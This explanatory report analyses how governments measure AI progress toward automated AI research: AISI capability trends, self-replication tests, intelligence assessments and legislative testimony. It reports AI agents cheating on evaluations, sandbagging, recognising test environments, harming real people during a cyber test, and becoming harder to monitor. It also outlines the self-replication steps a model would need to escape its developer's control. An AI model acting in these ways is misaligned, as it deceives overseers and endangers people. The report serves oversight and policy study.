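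AISI compares models with people in two ways. For biology and chemistry, people with PhDs or similar experience took the same tests as the models, scoring 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. For software and cyber tasks, experts estimate how long a skilled person would need. The model then attempts each task on its own, usually ten times, with tools such as a command line.

Errors in the experts' estimates of how long tasks take do not always distort the trend. If every estimate is double the true time, AISI will overstate the time horizon by a factor of two, but the doubling time will be right. If experts overestimate long tasks by a larger factor than short ones, progress will look faster than it is, because newer models complete more of the long tasks.

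AISI's charts usually show the best result achieved so far, so their lines never fall, and they rise in jumps when strong new models come out. A few flat months may mean only that no company has released anything, and it can take several releases to establish that the pace has changed.

### What the tasks leave out

AISI describes its software tasks as "well-scoped", which means somebody has already decided what to do and what counts as success. These decisions are a large part of the job in a laboratory, where a researcher has to choose which of twenty ideas deserves a month of computing time and then work out whether a disappointing result came from a bad idea or a bug in the code. In its November 2026 primer, AISI writes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

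In the Trends Report, AISI said it would also examine how well AI systems generate hypotheses, design experiments and predict their outcomes, and how AI affects the pace of scientific research. The plan appears in the chapter on chemistry and biology, but the same skills matter in AI research. These skills are harder to score because a good hypothesis may take months to confirm.

Even for work that the tests do cover, a success rate is not a speed-up. Suppose an engineer hands every hour-long task to AI, spends 10 minutes checking each result, and redoes the failures by hand. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the average task takes the engineer

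10 + 60 × (1 − p) minutes.

At a success rate of 5%, the task takes an average of 67 minutes, which is longer than the engineer would take alone. At 40% it takes 46 minutes, 1.3 times as fast as working alone, and at 90% it takes 16 minutes, nearly four times as fast. Real engineers do better at low success rates because they can avoid giving AI the tasks it is likely to fail. But the example shows why test scores can climb for years without much effect on the pace of research, and why the effect may then grow quickly.

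### Results from the Trends Report

The Trends Report draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems and focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025. The results that bear most on AI R&D automation are these:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Cyber tasks for someone with less than a year's experience | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
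| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Selected self-replication tasks | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |

The best-known figure in the Trends Report, a doubling time of eight months, is easy to misunderstand. In the executive summary, AISI writes that "performance in some areas" doubles every eight months. This refers to the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, not their success rate, since a rate of 60% cannot double. The body of the report calls eight months "an estimated upper bound" on the doubling time, so the true pace could have been faster. The summary omits this, and a minister who read only the summary would mistake a cautious estimate for the central one.

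The Trends Report gives no doubling time for AISI's own software tasks or its simplified AI R&D tasks. Cyber work shares much with AI research, including programming, debugging and following a long plan, but an attacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, while a researcher may have to wait for a training run to finish.

AISI also measured how much AI agents gain from better scaffolding. On a public set of software problems, agents with the best outside scaffolding outperformed the plain models by almost 40% in late 2024, though the gap later narrowed. In AISI's own cyber tests, two weeks of concentrated work on scaffolding raised one model's score by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold needed about 13% of the tokens an unoptimised one used to reach a 25% success rate.

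This last result matters for takeoff speed because using 13% of the tokens lets the same chips do almost eight times as much work at that level, without a new model or new hardware. Large training runs take months, but a company can change its scaffolding in an afternoon, and AI agents can write and test the changes. However, the saving applies to one set of tasks and starts from a scaffold that nobody had optimised, and a second eightfold saving will be hard to find.

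AISI tells readers not to treat the Trends Report as a forecast and warns that its tests may generally underestimate models' full capabilities. It still considers it plausible that the trend will lead to AGI or otherwise transformative AI "in the coming years". That judgement goes beyond the measurements, which end in 2025 and cover only selected tasks.

### Self-replication

RepliBench, which AISI released in spring 2025, is a set of 20 tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. In some, a model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider or pass the identity checks that financial services require. Others cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing a copy on new computers and keeping it running.

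On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two frontier models exceeded 60%. According to AISI, models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the machines. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

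A model's average score is a poor guide to whether it could complete the whole sequence. A model with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four 13% of the time. The chance would be lower if the later stages were harder, and higher if the model could retry after a failure.

The RepliBench scores also cannot show whether progress is accelerating, because percentages are a poor measure of speed. A success rate of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, and 60% to odds of 3 to 2, so the odds rose by a factor of about 28. Another 28-fold improvement would take the score from 60% to about 98%. On a chart, the first improvement is a rise of 55 points and the second only 38, so progress would seem to slow even though the odds had risen by the same factor.

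Self-replication is a different ability from AI research. Copying itself does not make a system smarter, and a company could fully automate its research with models that never leave its own computers. RepliBench matters for takeoff mainly because a system that could survive outside its developer's computers would be harder to stop if people wanted to halt AI development that was moving too fast.

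### Faster progress in 2026

In a separate post in May 2026, AISI wrote that cyber task lengths were doubling faster over time and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, gives the figures AISI sent to the prime minister in November. The doubling time had been eight months, had fallen to under five by February, and was shorter still for the strongest models released since then. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.3-fold if it doubles every five.

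Tests of long autonomous work show a similar trend. In the Trends Report, AISI described a simulated computer network where a model must find nine "flags", or short pieces of text, to complete an attack. Models increasingly found the easiest of the first three flags but rarely found the other two, even when AISI tested each flag separately. By May 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a skilled hacker about 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to solve one of these simulations from start to finish.

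These are probably different simulations, so the comparison is rough. Completing a 20-hour attack also doesn't mean that a model has a 20-hour time horizon, which would require it to succeed half the time on many tasks of about that length. But within five months, AISI went from saying that models struggle with realistic multi-step attacks to reporting complete ones.

The acceleration in cyber tasks resembles the one in METR's software tasks, where the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about three. This similarity makes it somewhat less likely that either trend is a quirk of one set of tasks. But the two results are not fully independent, because AISI uses METR's method and both organisations test many of the same models.

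Test scores also do not show why a trend has sped up. Companies may have spent more on training, found a better technique, or used AI to speed up their own work, and the scores would look alike in each case. Separating these causes requires studying a company from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR did this at Anthropic and found progress at roughly twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

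### What can distort the scores

The amount of computing power that testers allow a model affects its score. In one of its 2025 experiments, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. A model that fails within such a limit may succeed if given more tokens, and newer models tend to make better use of the extra tokens. In 2026, AISI found that raising the limits changed how capable models seemed, how hard a task they could solve and how fast frontier capabilities appeared to advance.

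This makes it hard to say exactly how much faster AI is improving. If testers kept the limit low for every model, they would miss some of what the newest models can do and understate the trend. If they raised it only for new models, part of the apparent progress would come from the larger budget. The fairest comparison is to rerun older models under the new limit, but companies sometimes withdraw old models, and each rerun costs money.

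In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds a shortcut to the answer and nobody notices, the testers will credit it with a skill it has not shown. To catch this, someone has to read the records of the agent's actions, which takes longer as agents work for longer.

Models could also perform badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to, including open-weight models (models that anyone can download) several generations behind the frontier. Its detection methods became less accurate when it moved from small models to a larger one on a more complicated task. By the time of the Trends Report, it had not detected a model sandbagging without being told to. In April 2026, an agent that AISI had placed in a closed test environment identified the institute by name and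 reconstructed part of its recent research. Testers can therefore no longer assume that a model doesn't know it is being tested.

Testing has become risky. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, with real-time monitoring and tighter control of internet access. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Restricting access makes the tests safer, but it may also make them less realistic and lower the scores. The pause left a gap in the government's measurements while the models were improving unusually fast.

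### Joint tests with the United States

The British and American governments agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together. According to AISI, their institutes published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. Both evaluations covered software and AI development as well as more familiar dangers such as cyberattacks, so the two governments were already checking models' ability to build AI before release.

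The American institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment that found Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. This comparison does not measure how quickly any developer's models are improving.

AISI also found in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap in ability may not have narrowed, however, because the same delay leaves a developer further behind when progress is faster. A developer eight months behind can complete tasks half as long as the leader's if task lengths double every eight months, and so can a developer five months behind if they double every five months. If progress sped up much further, a lead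 of only a few months could mean a larger gap in ability than any that exists today.

Pre-release tests are a safeguard against public misuse, since the public cannot misuse a model before it has access. They come late for AI R&D automation, because a company can use a new model in its research as soon as training ends, or even earlier, and may do so for months before releasing it. If the model sped up research sharply, the next one could be well advanced by the time an institute published its results. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges the problem in general terms, noting that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

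Other institutes have contributed less on this question. An international network of testing institutes, which met in Seoul in July 2026, works mainly on common methods. In July 2025, its members ran a joint exercise on AI agents that covered topics such as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Common methods would still help, because governments that measure time horizons differently could disagree about whether progress had accelerated.

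### AISI's primer on AI that builds AI

AISI discussed automated AI research in its primer of 30 November 2026. In 2024, it had funded Epoch AI's interviews with AI researchers on the subject. By the time of the primer, companies were already using the technology widely. AISI writes that AI agents write and run code, repair the systems on which research runs, and carry out experiments. In some projects, they also propose ideas and test them. AISI calls this growing delegation of research work AI R&D automation.

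AISI uses RSI in the strict sense, as the end point of increasing automation. This is clearer than treating RSI as either present or absent, because a company could increase the share of research it delegates to AI from a fifth to nine-tenths without reaching RSI. An official who waits for RSI before acting could therefore miss most of the acceleration.

AISI describes a potential feedback loop between AI and AI research. It considers the extent and speed of automation uncertain, and says there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up. Testing models can help show whether AI is acquiring the skills to do the research. Whether extra research effort would speed up progress depends on computing power and other bottlenecks, which these tests do not measure.

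AISI is more definite about why speed would matter. Faster research would bring forward abilities that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It could also outpace efforts to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. AISI's own testing is part of that work. For example, a six-week round of tests could be finished between two model releases six months apart, but if a company improved its internal models every month, the results would be out of date by the time the tests ended.

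Even if progress did not speed up, a model with an undetected flaw might also pass it on to its successor. As AI takes over more of the research, each model has more influence on the next, and AISI writes that a model might in principle build its successor almost unaided. The people overseeing the research would have fewer chances to notice the flaw because they would have done less of the work themselves. Partly for this reason, AISI also tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research if a company assigned it to them.

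The primer also discusses what developers could do and what evidence would help governments and the public track automation. AISI's existing tests could supply only part of that evidence. To estimate a speed-up, an outsider would need to know what share of research time AI has replaced, how much of the remaining time researchers spend checking its work, and whether the company is getting more progress from the same chips. It would also help to know how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one. Companies hold almost all of this information.

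AISI cannot compel companies to hand over information. In *Towards technical best practice*, AISI says progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that it will work with them on new technical practices and controls. It does not seek to impose requirements, although it hopes the resulting practices could later inform formal standards. Voluntary cooperation has given AISI early access to many models, but it may work less well for figures on research productivity, which a company's competitors and investors would also like to see.

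### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister the day before the primer came out. Burnham read part of their letter aloud at a parliamentary hearing, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors state that companies are using AI to build their next models, with "evidence that this is accelerating development". They call it "highly uncertain" how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement.

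The claim that AI is already accelerating development is stronger than anything in the Trends Report, and AISI's published tests could not establish it by themselves. It agrees with METR's findings at Anthropic, published earlier that month. The passage is cautious about RSI, however.

Some of the press coverage was less cautious. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes the statement that the prospect of RSI "has come a lot closer in recent months" to the letter, whereas Woollacott attributes a similar remark to Burnham himself. The source matters because a prime minister's impression carries less technical weight than a finding by the institute. The transcript passage also uses RSI in the strict sense, so AIAIAI.FYI's second-hand summary, in which RSI itself had sped up sharply, seems to have misreported what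 Burnham said.

Burnham also quoted the directors' conclusion. They believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Their judgement deserves some weight because they see unpublished test results. But it includes no probability or date, so nobody will be able to say later whether it was well calibrated.

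### Is monitoring keeping up?

AISI published evidence on one part of the directors' warning two days after the hearing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another AI model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. In May, AISI predicted that the conditions for this oversight would erode without intervention. Its tests of new models since then indicate that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than it expected.

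Taylor and colleagues describe a change in the models, so that a monitor that worked well on last year's agents may catch less from this year's. This is more specific than saying that monitoring lags behind AI, which could simply mean that companies have been slow to install good monitors, a problem they could fix with money and effort. According to The Straits Times, the directors also write in their letter that they see "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques in general will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

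Weaker monitoring could speed up or slow down research. In the earlier example, an engineer who spends 10 minutes checking each hour-long task works nearly four times as fast with an AI that succeeds 90% of the time. If the checks took 30 minutes because the AI's work had become harder to follow, the average task would take 36 minutes, making the engineer only 1.7 times as fast. A company that checked the work properly would therefore lose much of the benefit of automation, while one that kept its checks at 10 minutes would keep the speed but know less about what its AI had done.

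## Intelligence and national security assessments

AISI's directors told the prime minister they were "highly uncertain" whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. American and British intelligence agencies tie words such as "likely" to fixed percentages, so an intelligence assessment would have required a more exact phrase. But the agencies' main public assessments since 2023 never use these terms for takeoff. They discuss what states, criminals and terrorists might do with AI, and barely mention how quickly AI might improve.

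### Verbal probability scales

US intelligence agencies use the probability scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates these agencies, issued the directive. Britain's scale, the "probability yardstick", comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a senior government post.

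| American terms | Probability | British terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
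| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British scale has gaps, so no phrase corresponds to a probability of 38%. The two scales also differ in places. A 42% chance of a fast takeoff would be "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and a minister might well react differently to the two phrases.

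Analysts in both countries rate their confidence separately from the probability. Confidence depends on the quality and quantity of the evidence and on how well the analysts understand the subject. For example, an agency might write that AI is unlikely to automate all AI research by 2028, then say in a separate sentence that it has low confidence in this judgement because companies publish little about their internal work. The American directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, since readers could easily take "low confidence" to mean "improbable".

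Verbal scales have drawbacks. Dhami (2018) points out that agencies build on one another's reports, so a misunderstanding about uncertainty in one report can compound in the next. Misunderstandings can also compound when an argument has several steps. Suppose an agency judges it likely that AI will take over most AI research by 2030, and likely that progress would then accelerate sharply. Multiplying the low ends of the American range gives 30%, and the high ends give 64%. The combined claim could therefore be anything from "unlikely" to "likely", but a reader who has seen "likely" twice will probably think it is likely.

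Much of what officials have written about advanced AI relies on words such as "could", "may" and "potential", which are on neither scale. An author can use them to raise a danger without estimating how likely it is.

The American directive also says analysts must consider alternative hypotheses, especially when forecasting trends or when an improbable event could have a large impact. They should name signs that would change their minds, and should not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. A fast takeoff closely fits the cases the directive emphasises, so analysts have good reason to assess it and a format for doing so.

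### The American threat assessments

Congress requires the US intelligence agencies to publish an unclassified assessment of threats to the country every year. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2023) confined its assessment to serious threats "during the next year". The U.S. Intelligence Community (2024) added "primarily" before that phrase, and the next two editions kept the change. A takeoff that might begin in 2029 is well outside this one-year period.

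*DNI Haines Opening Statement on the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment* (Haines, 2023) listed emerging technologies with climate change and terrorism among the issues that cross borders. The assessment itself warned that new technologies, particularly AI and biotechnology, were spreading faster than companies and governments could shape norms for them.

The 2024 edition was slightly milder. *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* (Taylor, 2024) reports that it described a rate of development that made it "challenging" to shape such norms. Like the UN panel's main warning, both statements compare technology with the institutions that govern it, so they are little evidence of whether AI progress was accelerating. CyberScoop reported that the 2024 edition also described machine learning as moving AI "into its industrial age", with large economic effects and unintended consequences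 such as deepfakes, misinformation, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. These are mostly things that people might do with AI, and none involves AI improving itself.

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) dropped the general discussion of technology and organized its contents by adversary, so it covered AI only as something that other countries have or want. It judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, and that the Chinese army "probably" planned to use language models for deception and fake news. It also reported that Russia was using AI to make deepfakes and to counter drones. It did not discuss AGI, self-improvement or loss of control.

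The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) devoted a section of about a page to AI, calling it a "defining technology for the 21st century". The section covers AI in targeting, weapons design, cyber operations and intelligence analysis, as well as the importance of advanced chips and the competition with China. It describes global interest in AI, not AI's capabilities, as showing "no signs of slowing". Its only prediction about capabilities is that AI's impact on all industries and domains will grow in the coming years.

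The 2026 section includes new material on control. It says it is essential that people keep control "of the machines and how AI is used", and that military and intelligence applications need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reads the second passage as a warning about autonomy in warfare, which seems right given the preceding text. An autonomous drone that attacks the wrong target would be a much smaller failure of control than AI systems that nobody can bring back under control.

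Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, went further when she presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March. Her written statement (Gabbard, 2026) described AI capabilities as "rapidly advancing" and said people must remain in control of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This is the closest that the assessments and their opening statements come to loss of control in the wider sense. However, she gave it only one clause, did not explain how machines might come to act this way, and used "may", which is not on the probability scale. She did use the scale for a more familiar concern, saying that innovation in AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats.

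The written assessment also uses no term from the probability scale in its AI section, so it gives no rough probability for anything that AI might become able to do. The agencies use the scale freely elsewhere in the document. They write, for example, that China "probably" will keep seeking unification with Taiwan short of conflict, and that Chinese leaders "almost certainly" will weigh several factors before using force.

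The agencies were cautious even though published evidence was available. The 2026 assessment uses information available up to 14 March. By then, the International AI Safety Report had described a path of dramatic acceleration, and the OECD had published a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive work by 2030. The assessment does not dispute or endorse either.

The assessment's argument about competition with China also has a gap. The agencies write that leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, but they cannot say much about the size of that advantage without considering how fast AI improves. In a takeoff, a lead of a few weeks might matter more than a lead of a year does now, or it might matter little if the follower could steal the leading model.

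Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in 2026 that the agency would build "AI co-workers" into all of its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). By April of that year, the CIA had already produced one report with no human involvement. Ellis therefore expected AI to take over a growing share of a demanding research job, much as AI companies expect in their own field, but he was forecasting the CIA's adoption of AI rather than how fast AI would advance.

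### British assessments

Britain has no direct equivalent of the American annual assessment. Its public judgements come from government papers, occasional speeches by agency heads, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published an assessment of the safety and security risks of generative AI to 2025, alongside a broader discussion paper on frontier AI. The assessment said that, by 2025, generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, but that it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. It described digital risks such as cyberattacks and fraud as the most likely to materialise, and said generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025.

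The 2023 assessment was more open about the limits of forecasting than the American ones. It warned of significant potential for technological surprise and judged that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge, which on the British scale means at least a 95% chance. That forecast is so broad that it could hardly be wrong, and it does not say whether a sudden acceleration in AI progress is among the plausible surprises.

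In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. In May 2025 it extended the forecast to 2027, judging that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, and that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation would shrink further. It considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks unlikely before 2027 because skilled people would still have to take part.

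A year later this last judgement looked less certain. By May 2026, models had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack, and that summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The first was only a simulation, and people may disagree about whether the second was "advanced" in the NCSC's sense. Even a single attack that clearly qualified would not prove the forecast wrong, because "unlikely" means 25–35% on the British scale, and about three in ten events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster rates this way will happen. Still, the pace of AI progress seems by then to have made a two-year forecast about automation hard to rely on.

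Takeoff matters to the NCSC's work because faster AI research would bring forward the cyber abilities it tries to predict. However, its forecasts mostly treat improvements in AI as an input and cover how attackers and defenders will use them. They do not cover whether AI might speed up its own development.

The clearest British statement about loss of control came from Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, the domestic security service. In his annual speech in October 2025, he raised possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight. He said he was not predicting scenarios from films, but that it would be reckless to ignore the possibility of harm. He spoke five months before Gabbard and was more direct, because he described AI systems themselves as a potential source of danger. He gave no probability or date, and did not discuss how quickly such systems might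 arrive.

### Documents that did address advanced AI

Some other security documents were commissioned or written specifically to address AGI or automated AI development.

#### The October 2024 memorandum

In a national security memorandum on AI signed on 24 October 2024, President Biden told the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, before their public release, provided that companies cooperated. The institute had to examine whether the models could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of chemical or biological weapons, or carry out malicious actions autonomously. It also had to examine whether they could automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities.

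This last item made AI R&D automation a national security matter, but in a limited way. It covers AI that produces other dangerous AI, which is mainly a proliferation concern. A model could fail that test and still double the speed of research at the company that built it, for instance by running experiments for human engineers. A model that could build a copy of an older, dangerous system would pass the test without advancing the frontier.

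The memorandum ordered tests but did not predict the results. It also called for classified testing in areas such as cyber and nuclear threats, while the tests for automated AI development were part of the institute's voluntary programme. The institute's joint evaluations with Britain later that year produced some of the relevant data.

#### The Gladstone report

The State Department commissioned a much more alarming document from Gladstone AI, a small American consultancy it hired in late 2022 to study the security risks of advanced AI. The firm spoke to more than 200 people, including government officials, outside experts and staff of frontier AI companies, and published its action plan in March 2024. It identified two main dangers, weaponisation and loss of control, and compared the possible effect of advanced AI and AGI on global security to that of nuclear weapons.

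Gladstone proposed that companies should need permission from a new federal agency to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power, and that Congress should consider outlawing training above a higher limit. The US government paid for the report, but the report carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the views of the government or the State Department.

Gladstone's interviews reached people who might not have spoken publicly, including company staff worried about their employers' safety practices. But readers cannot check how representative these people were. Someone who fears a catastrophe has more reason to talk to a consultancy studying catastrophic risk than someone who thinks the subject is overblown. The firm also asked some laboratory staff for informal estimates of the chance that AI would cause global and irreversible harm in 2024. The estimates ranged from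 4% to 20%, and Gladstone acknowledged that they were probably subject to considerable bias. The harm did not happen, which is consistent with estimates this low.

Critics mostly attacked the recommendations. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed limit on training. The arrival of reasoning models later exposed the weakness of limits based on training compute. One of the report's three authors also left the firm to start a political action committee for AI safety, which gave sceptics a reason to see the plan as advocacy. These points do not refute the report's account of loss of control, but they do mean that the interviews are better evidence of what some insiders feared in 2023 than of how likely those fears were to come true.

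#### The AI futures committee

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 ordered the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must analyse the likely path of technologies that could lead to AGI, study what adversaries are doing, and propose policies for adopting and controlling such systems, including ways for people to override them. Its job differs from that of the national programme to reach AGI that Congress's US-China commission had already recommended.

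This mandate comes much closer to addressing takeoff than anything in the annual threat assessments, because it requires officials to forecast the technology and not just its users. It does not specifically require them to estimate how fast AI would improve after reaching human level, but it would be hard to analyze the path to AGI seriously without considering that question. The committee's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, so the law required no findings in 2026. The committee's members will also have institutional interests. A department that wants to buy advanced AI may find it easier to write about adoption than about systems it could not control.

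### Why takeoff is missing from the threat assessments

The simplest explanation is that intelligence agencies answer the questions governments give them. The annual assessment covers who threatens the United States and what they might do in the next year or so, and a general trend in technology is not an actor. The 2025 edition supports this explanation well, since it discusses AI only in its entries on other countries. The futures committee also supports it, since Congress asked about AGI and the Defense Department now has to answer.

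The agencies also look beyond adversaries and the next year when they consider a subject important enough. In its 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community projects that the number of missiles able to threaten the U.S. homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It also discusses the strain that ageing populations will put on European budgets. It devotes several paragraphs to a quantum computer that could break current encryption, although no country has built one and the agencies call the timing unclear. They could have treated AI that automates AI research in the same way.

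The location of the companies probably explains part of the difference. Most frontier models come from American firms, but American agencies mainly collect intelligence on foreigners and face strict legal limits on spying at home. The agencies may know more about a laboratory in Hangzhou than about one in San Francisco. That would make it hard for them to judge how much frontier research AI already does, though this might matter more to national security than most of what they can observe abroad.

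Politics may also affect what the public version covers. Defense One notes that the 2026 assessment contains no meaningful mention of AI in disinformation or election interference, topics that were prominent at the 2024 hearing. These uses of AI had continued, and Gabbard told senators that the assessment followed the priorities of President Trump's National Security Strategy. An omission may therefore reflect those priorities rather than a judgment by analysts that a danger is small.

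The public record also does not show what the agencies believe in private. Both the 2025 and 2026 assessments offer policymakers more information in a classified setting, and a secret estimate of takeoff speed could exist. The lack of an estimate in the public documents is therefore only weak evidence about the agencies' views.

Spies are good at finding out what somebody already knows, such as how many chips a Chinese company has, whether it has handed its experiments to AI agents, and how far its best internal model is ahead of its public one. These facts would help a government notice an acceleration early. But even a classified estimate could not settle whether AI research would speed up or run into diminishing returns once people were no longer needed, because nobody knows the answer yet.

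## Hearings, committee reports and legislative commissions

Since 2023, witnesses have told American and British legislators that AI could match people within a few years and surpass them soon afterwards. Legislators have rarely asked how long it would take to get from one to the other, but their work has led to some of the most drastic proposals in the official record, including a government race to build AGI and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

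### What testimony, reports and recommendations can establish

Testimony shows what a witness told legislators on a particular day. Witnesses before the US Senate often swear an oath, which gives them a strong reason to be honest about facts they know, such as what their company has tested. An oath does little to make forecasts more honest, since nobody can prove that a witness who predicted superhuman AI by 2028 didn't believe it. Legislators also choose whom to invite, so agreement among witnesses may reflect those choices more than opinion in the field.

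Committee members hear conflicting witnesses and then agree on a report. They can discount claims that serve a witness's interests and reach their own judgement. The report therefore shows what persuaded a group of politicians who had time to ask questions. But most of them are not specialists, and they cannot weigh evidence that no witness gave them.

A legislative commission is a body that a legislature sets up to study a subject and recommend action. Its recommendations are good evidence of what its members want, but weaker evidence of what they expect. A member could support a crash programme to build a technology while believing it has only a small chance of working.

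### Three accounts of speed in July 2023

On 25 July 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. All three said that AI was advancing very fast, but they gave different reasons, which have different implications for a takeoff.

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described progress as predictable. He estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every year. Together these give a yearly growth factor between

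2 × √2 × 2 ≈ 5.7 and 5 × 2 × 2 = 20.

Over three years, that is growth of between 180-fold and 8,000-fold. The estimates have held up fairly well. The International AI Safety Report later gave figures of fivefold annual growth in training compute and a two- to sixfold annual gain from algorithms, which together imply 10- to 30-fold growth a year.

Amodei's formula assumes constant growth rates and has no term for AI that improves its own algorithms, so it describes steady growth without a takeoff. He extrapolated from it and concluded that within two to three years AI might be able to fill in all the missing steps in making a biological weapon. It was still unclear in 2025 whether he was right, because Anthropic could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous knowledge of weapons.

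*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) came closer to the subject of takeoff. Bengio said he had once expected human-level AI in a few decades to a century, but now thought it plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. He thought that once AI worked on principles like those of human intelligence, it would probably surpass people at most cognitive tasks, because digital computers, unlike brains, can be connected to learn from many sources at once, and their programs are easy to copy. He said ChatGPT had absorbed in a few months an amount of text that would take a person tens of thousands of lifetimes to read.

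By this argument, AI could become superhuman without doing AI research, because a company with one system as capable as a person could run many copies and pool what they learned. That is a good reason to expect superhuman AI to follow human-level AI, but Bengio did not estimate how long it would take. He mentioned AI research by AI only in passing, when he referred to algorithms designed by researchers or "invented by the AI itself".

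Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, doubted that more data and computing power alone would lead to AGI. He thought AI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, including a consistent internal model of the world and the ability to plan over long periods. Nobody could say when they would come. To warn against complacency, Russell recalled that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in a speech in September 1933. The next morning, Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

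If Russell was right, Amodei's trend lines were a poor guide, because AI might make little progress for years and then advance suddenly. Russell also quoted the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". This is the closest the written testimony comes to a statement about takeoff speed, but Turing made the prediction before anyone had built a machine that could test it.

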